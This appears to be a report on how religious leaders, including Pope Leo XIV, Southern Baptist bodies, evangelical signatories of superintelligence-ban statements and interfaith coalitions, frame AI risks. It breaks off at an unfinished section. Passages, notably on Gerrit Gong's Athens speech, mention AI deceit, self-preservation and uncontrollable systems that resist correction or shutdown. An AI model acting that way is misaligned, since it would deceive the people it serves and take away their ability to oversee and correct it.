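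By October Leo was also using the word more narrowly and practically. In a post on X, he called for AI to be "disarmed" and addressed the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to review the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that he urged them to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He joined the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric, who had warned in August that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The Holy See is a party to the convention and can argue its case there, but the members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban.

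### The October address and the question of control

The post accompanied Leo's most important speech on AI since the launch, which he gave on 30 October to AI researchers and other experts at a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life. The Vatican published the speech as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he offered them five considerations to guide AI's development.

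According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), he argued in the speech that many of the ethical principles for AI are already familiar, and that the "most urgent" challenge is to identify international institutions that will put them into practice. The Rome Call had supplied principles six years earlier, but its weakness was that no institution enforced them. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* lists international oversight, clear lines of responsibility and the weapons ban among his demands. His call to identify institutions still falls short of a design for one. It is also a hard proposal for Republican voters to accept, since most of them would rather their country regulated AI independently.

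Leo also opposed giving AI agents rights or legal personhood. AFP (2026) reported in Japanese that he thinks responsibility for what agents do should lie clearly with the people who developed them. The law already treats companies as persons for some purposes, so that they can own property and face lawsuits. If it treated AI agents the same way, a developer might respond to a victim's claim by arguing that the agent is liable. Leo's argument is partly about what a human being is, but its practical side would also appeal to a lawyer with no religious beliefs.

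He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". A person who merely clicks "approve" does not meet that standard, and neither does an official who cannot understand why a system recommends a strike or has only three seconds to object. Francis had made a similar but more general demand at the G7.

Leo's language about losing control of AI, the safety movement's central fear, has changed somewhat. His launch address in May did not mention superintelligence or human extinction. He came closest to discussing loss of control when he relayed troubling accounts of autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". In October he spoke more generally, saying that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences "cannot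 be adequately foreseen or controlled". He also said that people have a responsibility to guide AI's applications, change them and, when necessary, reject them.

This principle is very useful to safety advocates, but it is easy to overstate. "Consequences" can include unemployment and loneliness as well as a system that resists its operators. Rejecting an application means refusing to use AI for some purpose, such as choosing targets, and someone could do that and still train a dangerous model. Leo's sentence is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but it isn't enough to fairly report that he supports one.

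Leo kept returning to the subject between May and October. In July the Vatican sent a video presentation of the encyclical to the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed the accompanying message, *Introductory Message to the Video Presentation of the Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on Leo's behalf. In August Leo addressed Catholic politicians from around the world, whose annual meeting was on AI and human dignity. He called this "one of the defining questions of our age" in *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026).

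### AI researchers at the Vatican

The Church had been talking to the technology industry for years before the encyclical. Since 2016 the Vatican has hosted the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings between technologists, philosophers and theologians. In 2024 Francis appointed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose members advise the Vatican and need not be Catholic. Leo addressed the academy on 24 September 2026 and asked for a "responsible and discerning approach" to AI and climate change, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change*.

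Some Catholic experts have gone further than the popes. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Francis on AI, signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Benanti's signature shows that a priest close to the Vatican's work on AI shared the safety movement's main concern, but it does not commit the pope or the Church.

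The Vatican invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for his research on what happens inside AI models, to the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Olah praised the pope for engaging with the industry directly. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that he also acknowledged that computer scientists cannot settle AI's ethical limits by themselves, because ambition, competition and other incentives influence the people who develop it. This concession is notable from a founder of a leading AI company, and it supports Leo's case for public control. Leo thanked Olah by name and, on behalf of the Church, accepted an invitation "to walk together".

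Olah's presence also had drawbacks. Anthropic sells the technology the encyclical addresses, and appearing beside the pope can help a company's reputation. Because of the company's early ties to effective altruism, the event also gave anyone who wanted to connect the Vatican with that movement a photograph to use. It would be harder to show that Olah or Anthropic had shaped the text. Leo said he had listened to scientists and engineers, political leaders, parents and teachers, and most of the encyclical's themes were already present in *Antiqua et Nova* or in much older Catholic teaching. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* attributes the "very troubling voices" on autonomous weapons to his conversations with industry leaders, but in the speech Leo mentioned those voices separately from the scientists and engineers and did not identify them.

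Leo told the launch audience that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to replace experts. That is sensible, but it means the Vatican has to rely on outsiders to understand what AI systems can do, and those outsiders disagree. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, while Olah's company is training some of the most capable models in the world. In October, Tegmark praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI, as Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports. Both men welcomed the pope's intervention, which suggests Leo has not yet said anything that would force him to choose between them.

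## What have evangelicals, Southern Baptists and other faith groups said?

In October 2025 two well-known American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is further than either pope has gone. Their position is unusual among Protestants. The Southern Baptist texts, which go back to 2019, mostly concern human dignity and the use of AI in churches, and include very few requests to governments. Other faith groups have tended to speak through joint declarations, in which the strongest sentence about advanced AI is easy to miss.

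### Southern Baptists, from 2019 to 2026

The ERLC released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. In its retrospective, *Nine months later*, the ERLC called the statement the first set of AI principles from a Protestant group. About 65 leaders initially endorsed it, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), and the number later passed 70. They included the pastor Matt Chandler, the theologian Wayne Grudem and J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention. WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* also lists Jim Daly, president of Focus on the Family, so support extended well beyond Southern Baptists.

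The statement has twelve articles, each made up of affirmations and denials. In the first, the signatories affirm that God made every person in his image, and deny that anyone should use technology to "usurp or subvert" the dominion over creation that God gave to humans alone. Other articles cover medicine, bias, sexuality, privacy and policing. In article 7 the signatories reject "lives of pure leisure", even if AI makes society rich enough to afford them. Article 10 requires human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. The ERLC later reprinted all twelve articles in *The Work of Our Hands*, its 2025 guide for churches.

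Article 11 comes closest to the safety movement's concerns. The signatories deny that anyone should ever delegate governing authority to AI, "even in a highly advanced state". That would rule out a government deliberately handing its decisions to a machine, but it does not address what safety researchers fear, which is a system gaining power that nobody meant to give it.

Christian technologists liked the statement but found gaps in it. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, called it "a pioneering move" but thought it weaker on practical problems than on theology. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the text before publication, found it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. A church that believes people are prone to pride and greed has its own reasons to doubt that competing companies will restrain themselves.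 Speaking at the Vatican seven years later, Chris Olah made a similar point about ambition and competition.

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution called *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. A spokesperson for the convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission said no national denomination had passed a definitive statement on AI ethics before (McWhorter, 2023, *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI*). The delegates wanted Christians to approach AI with hope "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They said human dignity must be central to any regulation, and they called on civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" the technology with the utmost care.

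Brent Leatherwood, who then led the ERLC, said the resolution would be the cornerstone of its advocacy on AI. The word "regulate" helps with that because it shows that the delegates accepted a role for government. But they named no law, agency or type of system, so a senator could quote the resolution to support either licensing the most capable models or adopting only light rules against fraud.

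*The Work of Our Hands*, by the ERLC's researchers, sets out six theological principles and then works through twelve scenarios that a pastor might face in any week. In one, a church planter (a pastor who starts new congregations) wonders whether AI may help with his sermons, and the researchers tell him to study the Bible passage himself before he consults any software. In another, a woman on a long waiting list for counselling considers a therapy chatbot, which they strongly advise against. They are more positive about live translation for migrants, provided the church also works towards finding a leader who speaks the migrants' language. They write most urgently about a lonely teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot and discussed self-harm with it. Parents, church leaders, technologists and policymakers "must wake up", they write, to what such conversations are doing to people.

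None of those scenarios involves a system that escapes its developers' control. The researchers expect much of the current hype about AI to level off as the technology becomes common, while many safety advocates expect the most disruptive systems to arrive soon.

Southern Baptist leaders produced another text, the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Lifeway, the denomination's publishing house, released in June. Lifeway had invited pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist agency to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, on 10 April. The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) reports that Jason Thacker, an ethicist at Southern Seminary and the ERLC, was the main drafter. The statement thanks the heads of four Southern Baptist agencies, including Lifeway and the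 ERLC, and of all six seminaries for their "cooperation and support", but does not list them as signatories.

The Brentwood group wrote for ministers and asks nothing of Congress or AI companies. It wants pastors to be open with their congregations about using AI, to be extremely careful about putting members' personal information into it, and never to let AI replace counselling or personal discipleship. Many pastors need this sort of help. In a Lifeway survey, 10% of Protestant pastors said they used AI regularly and 32% were experimenting with it, while 18% deliberately avoided it and 20% ignored it.

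The convention's annual meeting opened in Orlando on 9 June, just after the statement's release, and the delegates adopted eleven resolutions. None of the titles listed in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) mentions AI. The closest is a resolution on the physically gathered church in a digital age, which supports digital tools as an aid to ministry but says they cannot replace the care of pastors and fellow members. The delegates did take positions on other public questions, including immigration, assisted suicide, political violence and antisemitism. The 2023 resolution is the only delegate vote in Lifeway's list of earlier Southern Baptist work on AI.

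### The letter to President Trump

A very different evangelical text, an open letter to President Trump, appeared on 21 May 2025. It came from Johnnie Moore, a public relations executive who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, the president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during the 2016 campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). The Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists and published it as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

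The letter came from a few people with access to the president and was not a mass petition. About a dozen prominent evangelicals backed it at its release, including Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, the president of the American Association of Christian Counselors. Other people could add their names online, and the published list has 32 names, including a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father".

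It praised Trump lavishly, calling him "the AI President" and saying that divine providence had made him the world's leader so that he could guide AI. The flattery also implied a request. It told him that God had positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase evangelical readers would recognise from the Book of Esther, where Mordecai uses it to persuade a queen to risk her life and speak up for her people.

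On competition with other countries, the authors wrote, "There is no alternative. We must win." They wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down, but they added that the country should not do whatever it takes to win. They wrote that it should quickly build tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody ...". They cited Elon Musk's warnings, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment and Sam Altman's remark that AI might plausibly end the world. Like the signatories of the 2019 statement, they objected to a future without work, which they said virtually all religious traditions warn against.

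Whether the two halves of the letter are consistent depends on what the race is for. A country could lead the world in medical AI, industrial robots and drones without building anything it could not control. But according to Perrigo, Trump had embraced the idea of racing China to artificial general intelligence. In that race, the letter's advice amounts to moving towards artificial general intelligence as fast as possible and stopping before reaching it. The letter did not say what America should do if China refused to stop.

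Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in an interview for The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. His worries included "uncontrollable machines", hostile use of AI and the loss of office jobs. He also warned against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he said the United States had halted for thirty years because of "bad, paranoid policy". Pope Leo later used the nuclear comparison for a different purpose, to argue for public control of a dangerous technology.

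The letter's only specific request was for Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing agency or council, to consider what AI "should do" as well as what it can do. The council would include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive was not commercial. Moore told The Christian Post that it should be non-partisan, chosen on merit and independent of lobbyists. The letter did not ask for a law, a licence or a pause.

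It is uncertain whether Trump acted on the request. There is no clear sign that he created a new council, but the letter's wording would have let him assign the work to an existing body without much publicity. His officials did not adopt the letter's tone. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported in October 2025 that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed "existential risk" from AI, and that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

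### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. By July 2026 the institute counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

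*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement of the statement, lists three religious figures among the leading signatories: Moore, Kim and the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti. Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, so his signature suggests support from a broader and less Trump-aligned part of the evangelical world than Moore's does. The political commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. Both have many religious listeners, but neither speaks for a church.

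Moore explained his decision by repeating, word for word, the letter's sentence about tools and uncontrollable machines. He went further by calling creating superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". In five months he had gone from asking for an advisory council to asking for a prohibition. Kim was more cautious, warning against a race to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which implies he might accept it with the right parameters.

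The statement leaves room for that view, because the prohibition would end once both conditions held. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, how to measure public support or which authority would enforce the rule. This makes it easier for conservatives to sign, since a pastor can support the statement without endorsing an international agreement.

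Transformer treated Moore's signature as further evidence that concern about advanced AI is strong on the religious right, but one signature is weak evidence for that. It shows that an early Trump supporter was willing to disagree publicly with the administration, but neither the members of the churches he works with nor the members of Kim's association voted on the statement.

Some religious organisations have since signed a related text in their own names. On 4 March 2026 the institute announced a set of shared principles in Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the signatories included Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. An organisation's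 signature commits it more clearly than its president's does, but these signatories are too varied for the declaration to be called a conservative or Christian document.

### Rome, Athens and the five principles

The superintelligence statement came out on the same day as another declaration that Moore and Kim signed. They were in Rome on 21–22 October 2025 for an AI ethics summit organised by the American Security Foundation, a US group. About 40 people took part, including evangelicals, Catholics, Jews and Latter-day Saints, according to Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith and protecting* (2025). Benanti helped open the meeting.

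The signatories of the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence described themselves as Jewish and Christian. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* names among them Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem, Rabbi David Bashevkin, and Kristine Torjesen, who leads BioLogos, a Christian organisation focused on science. Ryan T. Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, and his colleague Carter Snead also signed, according to the think tank's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025).

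The Joint Statement sets out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. It also calls for independent evaluation of AI systems and protection for children, and says that people must refuse to worship AI "no matter its achievements". The National Association of Evangelicals called the statement the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which is the name of a separate Vatican pledge from 2020. The Joint Statement quotes Popes Francis and Leo but is not a papal document.

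In its boldest passage, which is separate from the five principles, the signatories said that humanity needs a "collective moral red line" and that nobody should develop superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". Those conditions are nearly the same as the ones in the Future of Life Institute's better-known statement. Anderson and the rabbis therefore endorsed something close to a conditional ban, even if they never signed the institute's statement.

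Summaries of the declaration tend to omit its red line on superintelligence. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, which reports on the coalition's next meeting, lists the five principles but leaves out superintelligence. A reader who saw only that list would think mainly of chatbots that make mistakes or leak private information, but a system could be accurate and protect everyone's data and still be too capable for anyone to restrain.

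The summit's practical plans also concerned chatbots. Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, called the rise of AI "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". He wanted believers to use their power as consumers to change what AI companies do. He also proposed grading models on how they treat religion, and thought many would get an F. Computer scientists at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities agreed to develop the tests for this grading.

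The coalition met again in Athens in late May 2026, just after the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*. It reaffirmed the Joint Statement and launched the Moral Compass initiative, which will bring religious and technical people together, train faith leaders and measure how AI systems perform. In a *Wall Street Journal* article about the two meetings, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim argued that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". He based this on the idea that people are made in the image of God. He wrote that kings in the ancient Near East claimed to bear a god's image to justify their power, but that in Genesis everybody has that dignity, including slaves.

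Gerrit W. Gong gave the most detailed speech on advanced AI at the Athens summit. He is one of the Twelve Apostles, the second-highest governing body of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which published the speech as *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility* (2026). Gong said that AI might match or surpass people at many cognitive tasks within two to five years. He warned that AI is concentrating information, technology and capital, and that concentrated power undermines freedom. He also said people need to reduce tendencies in AI systems such as deceit, self-preservation and a "will to power", which he considered more serious because "we really do not know how AI black boxes work".

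Safety researchers would recognise that list, as well as Gong's request that people keep the ability to pause before acting on a machine's recommendation. His solution is less familiar. He accepted the need for guardrails but said AI needs "reasons—not only rules", and suggested that developers teach it good character from scripture, professional codes, great literature and Nobel Prize speeches. Developers already try to train models to behave well, but a model can learn to describe good character fluently without acting on it when it matters, and better training text does not obviously solve that. Gong did not call for a ban on superintelligence.

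He also reported on the universities' tests, which measure whether AI models portray believers and their faiths "accurately, honestly, and respectfully". He cited a review of 12,000 papers on bias in language models, fewer than 0.2% of which were mainly about religion. The consortium's early results suggest that a new model sometimes shows more religious bias than the one before it. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes the project as the first of its kind. The tests may well make chatbots fairer to religious users, but a model could pass all of them and still be dangerous.

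### Jewish, Muslim and wider interfaith statements

Jewish and Muslim leaders have made many of their statements on AI jointly, often with the Vatican. The RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* records that the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate helped organise the 2023 ceremony at which Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call. Ari Berman, president of Yeshiva University in New York, said that Jewish tradition had been debating such questions for millennia, according to Queens Jewish Link's *Multifaith alliance of global religious and technology leaders signals commitment*.

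At one of the signing ceremonies before the Hiroshima meeting, the religious leaders and experts present went beyond the Call's voluntary approach. USCCB's *North Star* reports that they agreed technology is advancing too fast and on too large a scale for voluntary rules to be enough. They wanted international regulation that would encourage openness and adherence to clear ethical principles. Leo made a similar argument in October 2026.

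Eleven world religions took part in a July 2024 event in Hiroshima, where the Rome Call gained sixteen signatories, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). In a Hiroshima Appeal, summarised in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace*, the organisers asked people to use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and urged governments to end all armed conflicts immediately. It was natural to treat AI as a question of war and peace in a city destroyed by an atomic bomb, but few American conservatives would see an appeal to end every war as a practical AI policy.

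Muslim bodies have continued this work at international meetings. On 8 July 2026 the Muslim Council of Elders (2026) held a panel at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on whether AI is a "global common good", with speakers from religion and industry. The panel's stated purpose was to find shared values for guiding AI's development. By calling AI a common good, the organisers emphasised who shares in its benefits.

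Another group of faith leaders has gone directly to the AI companies. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, held its first roundtable in New York on 30 April 2026. *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI, developing covenant* lists later meetings in cities including Nairobi, Shanghai and Bengaluru, and a final summit in Abu Dhabi. Arab Times (2026) reports that Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives attended the New York meeting. The organisers hope the companies will eventually abide by a shared set of norms, but it will be hard for the faith groups themselves to agree on one. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that religious communities "see priorities differently".

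At least one interfaith group has tried to frame AI in the Trump administration's terms. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), written while the United States held the G20 presidency, quotes Trump's executive order on American leadership in AI, including its aim of "human flourishing". The drafters say religious leaders share this focus, but they politely disagree with the order's emphasis on American dominance by adding that the focus should extend to the whole world.

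### Evangelicals who welcome AI

Many of the evangelicals who worry about AI are also enthusiastic about it. The 2019 statement called medical advances from AI expressions of God's "common grace", meaning the good that God gives to believers and unbelievers alike. Parker still wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do for society. The letter to Trump said that its signatories' ministries use the latest technology to reach countless millions of people online. Moore spoke of an "opportunity cost" in failing to teach the public about the benefits, such as cures for disease. A church that believes God told people to cultivate the earth can regard building AI as part of that work, and a church that wants to preach to the whole world can use AI for translation.

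The Southern Baptist texts also give a religious reason not to be afraid. The signatories of the 2019 statement expected AI "that will far surpass many human abilities" in article 12, a bold prediction at the time. They nevertheless said they did not fear the future, because God is omniscient and nothing people create can thwart his plan or "supplant humanity as his image bearers". The delegates of 2023 added that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way", which implies that an AI company could not end it by accident.

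The texts do not require believers to conclude that talk of an AI takeover is foolish or even faithless, though some will. On the Southern Baptist view, human worth does not depend on power or ability, so people could lose control to machines and still bear God's image, just as enslaved people did. On any Christian account, God's plan for history has also allowed plagues and world wars. Someone who trusts that humanity will survive until God decides otherwise can still want to prevent a catastrophe that kills a billion people.

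An advocate who presents AI mainly as a threat of human extinction may therefore contradict a doctrine that many evangelicals hold firmly. The letter to Trump avoided this problem by objecting to machines "that nobody knows how to control", an objection readers can accept whatever they believe about how the world will end.

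## Which risks do religious leaders stress, and how do they put them?

Most religious leaders who speak about AI start with human dignity, then turn to harms their listeners can already picture, such as lost jobs, lonely teenagers and weapons that choose their own targets. Few start with loss of control over AI, the risk that worries safety researchers most. For each concern, the table lists the main texts where it appears and the policy it most directly supports.

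| Concern | Main texts | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and the image of God | *Antiqua et Nova*, *Magnifica Humanitas*, all the Southern Baptist texts | People answer for decisions made with AI |
| Idolatry and Babel | *Antiqua et Nova*, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Joint Statement from Rome | None directly |
| Work | *Magnifica Humanitas*, the 2019 evangelical statement, the letter to Trump | Protection for jobs |
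| Children and artificial companions | *The Work of Our Hands*, the Joint Statement | Safety rules for chatbots |
| Concentrated power | *Magnifica Humanitas*, Gong's speeches in Istanbul and Athens | Public oversight of AI companies |
| War | Francis's G7 speech, *Antiqua et Nova*, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the 2019 statement | Human control of lethal force |
| Loss of control | The letter to Trump, the Joint Statement, briefly *Antiqua et Nova* | A conditional ban on superintelligence |
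| The end times | The 2019 statement, the 2023 Southern Baptist resolution, the Brentwood Statement | None directly |

Loss of control is the only one of these concerns that directly supports limits on superintelligence, but it is also the concern with the least theological argument behind it in these texts.

### Dignity and the image of God

In 2023, Southern Baptist delegates put the argument from the image of God in philosophical terms, objecting to ideas of humanity "rooted merely in human capabilities rather than in divinely granted ontological status" (quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, 2023). Ontological status means what something is, as opposed to what it can do. On this view, human worth comes from God, so no advance in AI can change it. If worth came from ability instead, a machine that outperformed people would be worth more than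 they are, and a chatbot would already be worth more than a baby.

Many speakers add a separate claim, that AI has no inner life. The Brentwood Statement, which Lifeway published, describes AI tools as "not moral subjects" and warns ministers against blurring the line between people and machines. A believer could accept the argument about human worth and still be unsure whether a machine can feel, which is at least partly a scientific question. Cameron Berg, who founded a group that studies AI consciousness, answered the encyclical with an opinion article asking whether the pope would one day owe AI an apology, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *WSJ: Will the Pope Apologize to AI?* (2026). If researchers came to believe that some AI systems suffer, this would weaken a pastor's case for human worth if it rested on machines' lack of feeling, but not if it rested on God's choice.

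The policy that follows most naturally is to hold people responsible for what AI does. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* states that "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God" are morally responsible for how people develop and use AI. A company could not then blame its software for damage the software did, and Leo XIV rejects legal personhood for AI for the same reason. This reasoning also requires a human judge in a courtroom and a human counsellor in a church. It doesn't determine how capable a system a government should let a company build.

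### Idolatry, Babel and concentrated power

Other religious writers share the Vatican's fear that people will make an idol of AI. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the blogger religionprof (2026) worries much more that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine" than that AI will become sentient and rebel. The conservative Patriot Post's *Has AI Made God Unnecessary?* (2026) makes a related complaint about AI's promise "to turn judgment itself into a technical process". It argues that people who accept that promise stop asking what is good and ask only what works.

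Churches can also make an idol of AI. William Jones (2025), in *God, Humanity and AI*, describes a church in Lucerne that set up a chatbot to answer questions as if it were Jesus, and then had to deny rumours that the chatbot was hearing confessions. Other religious uses are more modest. Deseret News (2026) compares Magisterium AI, which draws on a large collection of Catholic texts, to a very advanced librarian. Asking such a tool what the Church teaches does not make an idol of it, though the difference may be less obvious to someone in distress late at night.

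Religious critics also make this charge against the people who build AI, some of whom use religious language themselves. Jones cites Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who founded a "church of AI", and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who has said, "We will create God in our own image." He connects them with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including death. *Building God, Fearing Doom*, a Religion News Service podcast episode presented by Woodward (2026) and his colleague Amanda Henderson, similarly finds a "theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley. Crisis Magazine's *The New AI Religion* (2026), a conservative Catholic podcast, discusses Anthropic's interest in AI consciousness in similar terms.

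These colourful examples may not be typical. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, the theologian Charles Camosy (2026) accepts that transhumanism has a foothold in the industry but argues that many people at the AI laboratories share the Catholic Church's view of humanity. A preacher who accuses everyone at the laboratories of building a god will alienate people who might have helped.

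In the story of Babel, some people's pride had consequences for everybody, so the story makes a political point as well as a religious one. Business Report (2025) gives two versions of this worry. Pope Francis had warned of the old temptation "to become like God without God". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore agreed, but complained of individuals who assume "godlike powers" so that they can "make decisions for the rest of us". Moore's version is easier for an unbeliever to accept because it concerns an injustice to other people as well as an offence against God. The Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit W. Gong made much the same argument in Istanbul in July 2025, when he objected to a "relative few" who think they know best for all society.

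Conservatives who already resent large technology companies may find this the most appealing religious argument. It supports public oversight and breaking up or restraining the largest firms. But safety advocates should be careful with it, because dividing the industry among more companies would spread power more widely but might also leave more of them racing to build the same dangerous system. Conservatives who distrust the United Nations could also answer the pope by citing Babel against an international regulator, since in Genesis God scatters people who had united on a single project.

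### Work, children and companions

The evangelical letter to President Trump objected to a future in which machines replace human work and, as Fox News reports, also warned against lives lived "without any guardrails". Christians have traditionally treated work as part of a good human life, and only its hardship as a punishment, because in Genesis God puts Adam in the garden to tend it before Adam sins. The objection to ending work puzzles some technologists, who assume that people would be glad to stop working if machines made everybody rich.

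Mainline Protestants share the concern but connect it to different politics. The Christian Century's *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises* presents workers and the natural environment as sacrifices made to AI, which turns a complaint about employers into one about idolatry. Conservatives tend to link work to the household. *A Future for the Family*, a statement published in the religious journal *First Things* and quoted by Jones, calls for innovation that would "dignify work and empower the household". Both groups could support limits on automation, though they would probably disagree about taxes and trade unions.

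*A Future for the Family* is more important for its appeal on behalf of children. Its signatories included Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, and Albert Mohler, president of Southern Seminary, who also supported the Brentwood Statement. They wanted Americans to guard "the human body, childhood, and the family" against technologies that degrade people. Jones understands them to mean that the state should step in if necessary, a notable concession from conservatives who usually prefer to leave businesses alone.

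The theological argument is that God entrusts children to parents, and that children learn to love by living with people who have needs and faults of their own. On this view, an AI companion that never tires and seldom disagrees teaches them to expect something no human friend can give. Jones cites a 2025 survey in which companionship had become the most common use of generative AI and "finding purpose" ranked third. He also describes a boy who took his own life after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character.

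Harm to children from companion chatbots has the clearest route to legislation of the concerns in the table. Parents understand it without technical explanation, the victims are identifiable, and a legislator can respond with age checks or a right to sue. But a law that protected every child from companion chatbots could leave a company's most capable model unregulated, particularly if the company used it only internally.

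### War and loss of control

On war, the popes and the evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement on AI largely agree. They hold that killing can be justified, if at all, only when someone has judged it necessary and proportionate and can bear the guilt if that judgement is wrong. A machine can do neither, they argue, so humans must control every decision to kill. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast about how capable AI will become.

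The religious case about loss of control is less developed. The letter to Trump took its warnings from technology executives, and its objection to uncontrollable machines could have come from any secular campaigner. But the Southern Baptist texts contain the materials for a religious argument: God gives human beings dominion over the earth, which makes them answerable to him for what they do with it, and the 2023 delegates held that people alone are responsible for AI. People cannot properly answer for a machine they cannot correct or switch off, so building one on purpose would be a failure of duty even if it did no harm.

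Southern Baptists have not taken that last step as a body, but Jones comes closer to it than most religious writers. He expects people to cede control to machines gradually even without a sudden leap in ability, and he describes superhuman autonomous systems as uncontrollable "by nature", which no one has proved. He calls for "some combination of licensing, safety standards, and liability". His reason for acting is religious, but he takes these measures from the AI safety movement, citing Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute.

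### The end times

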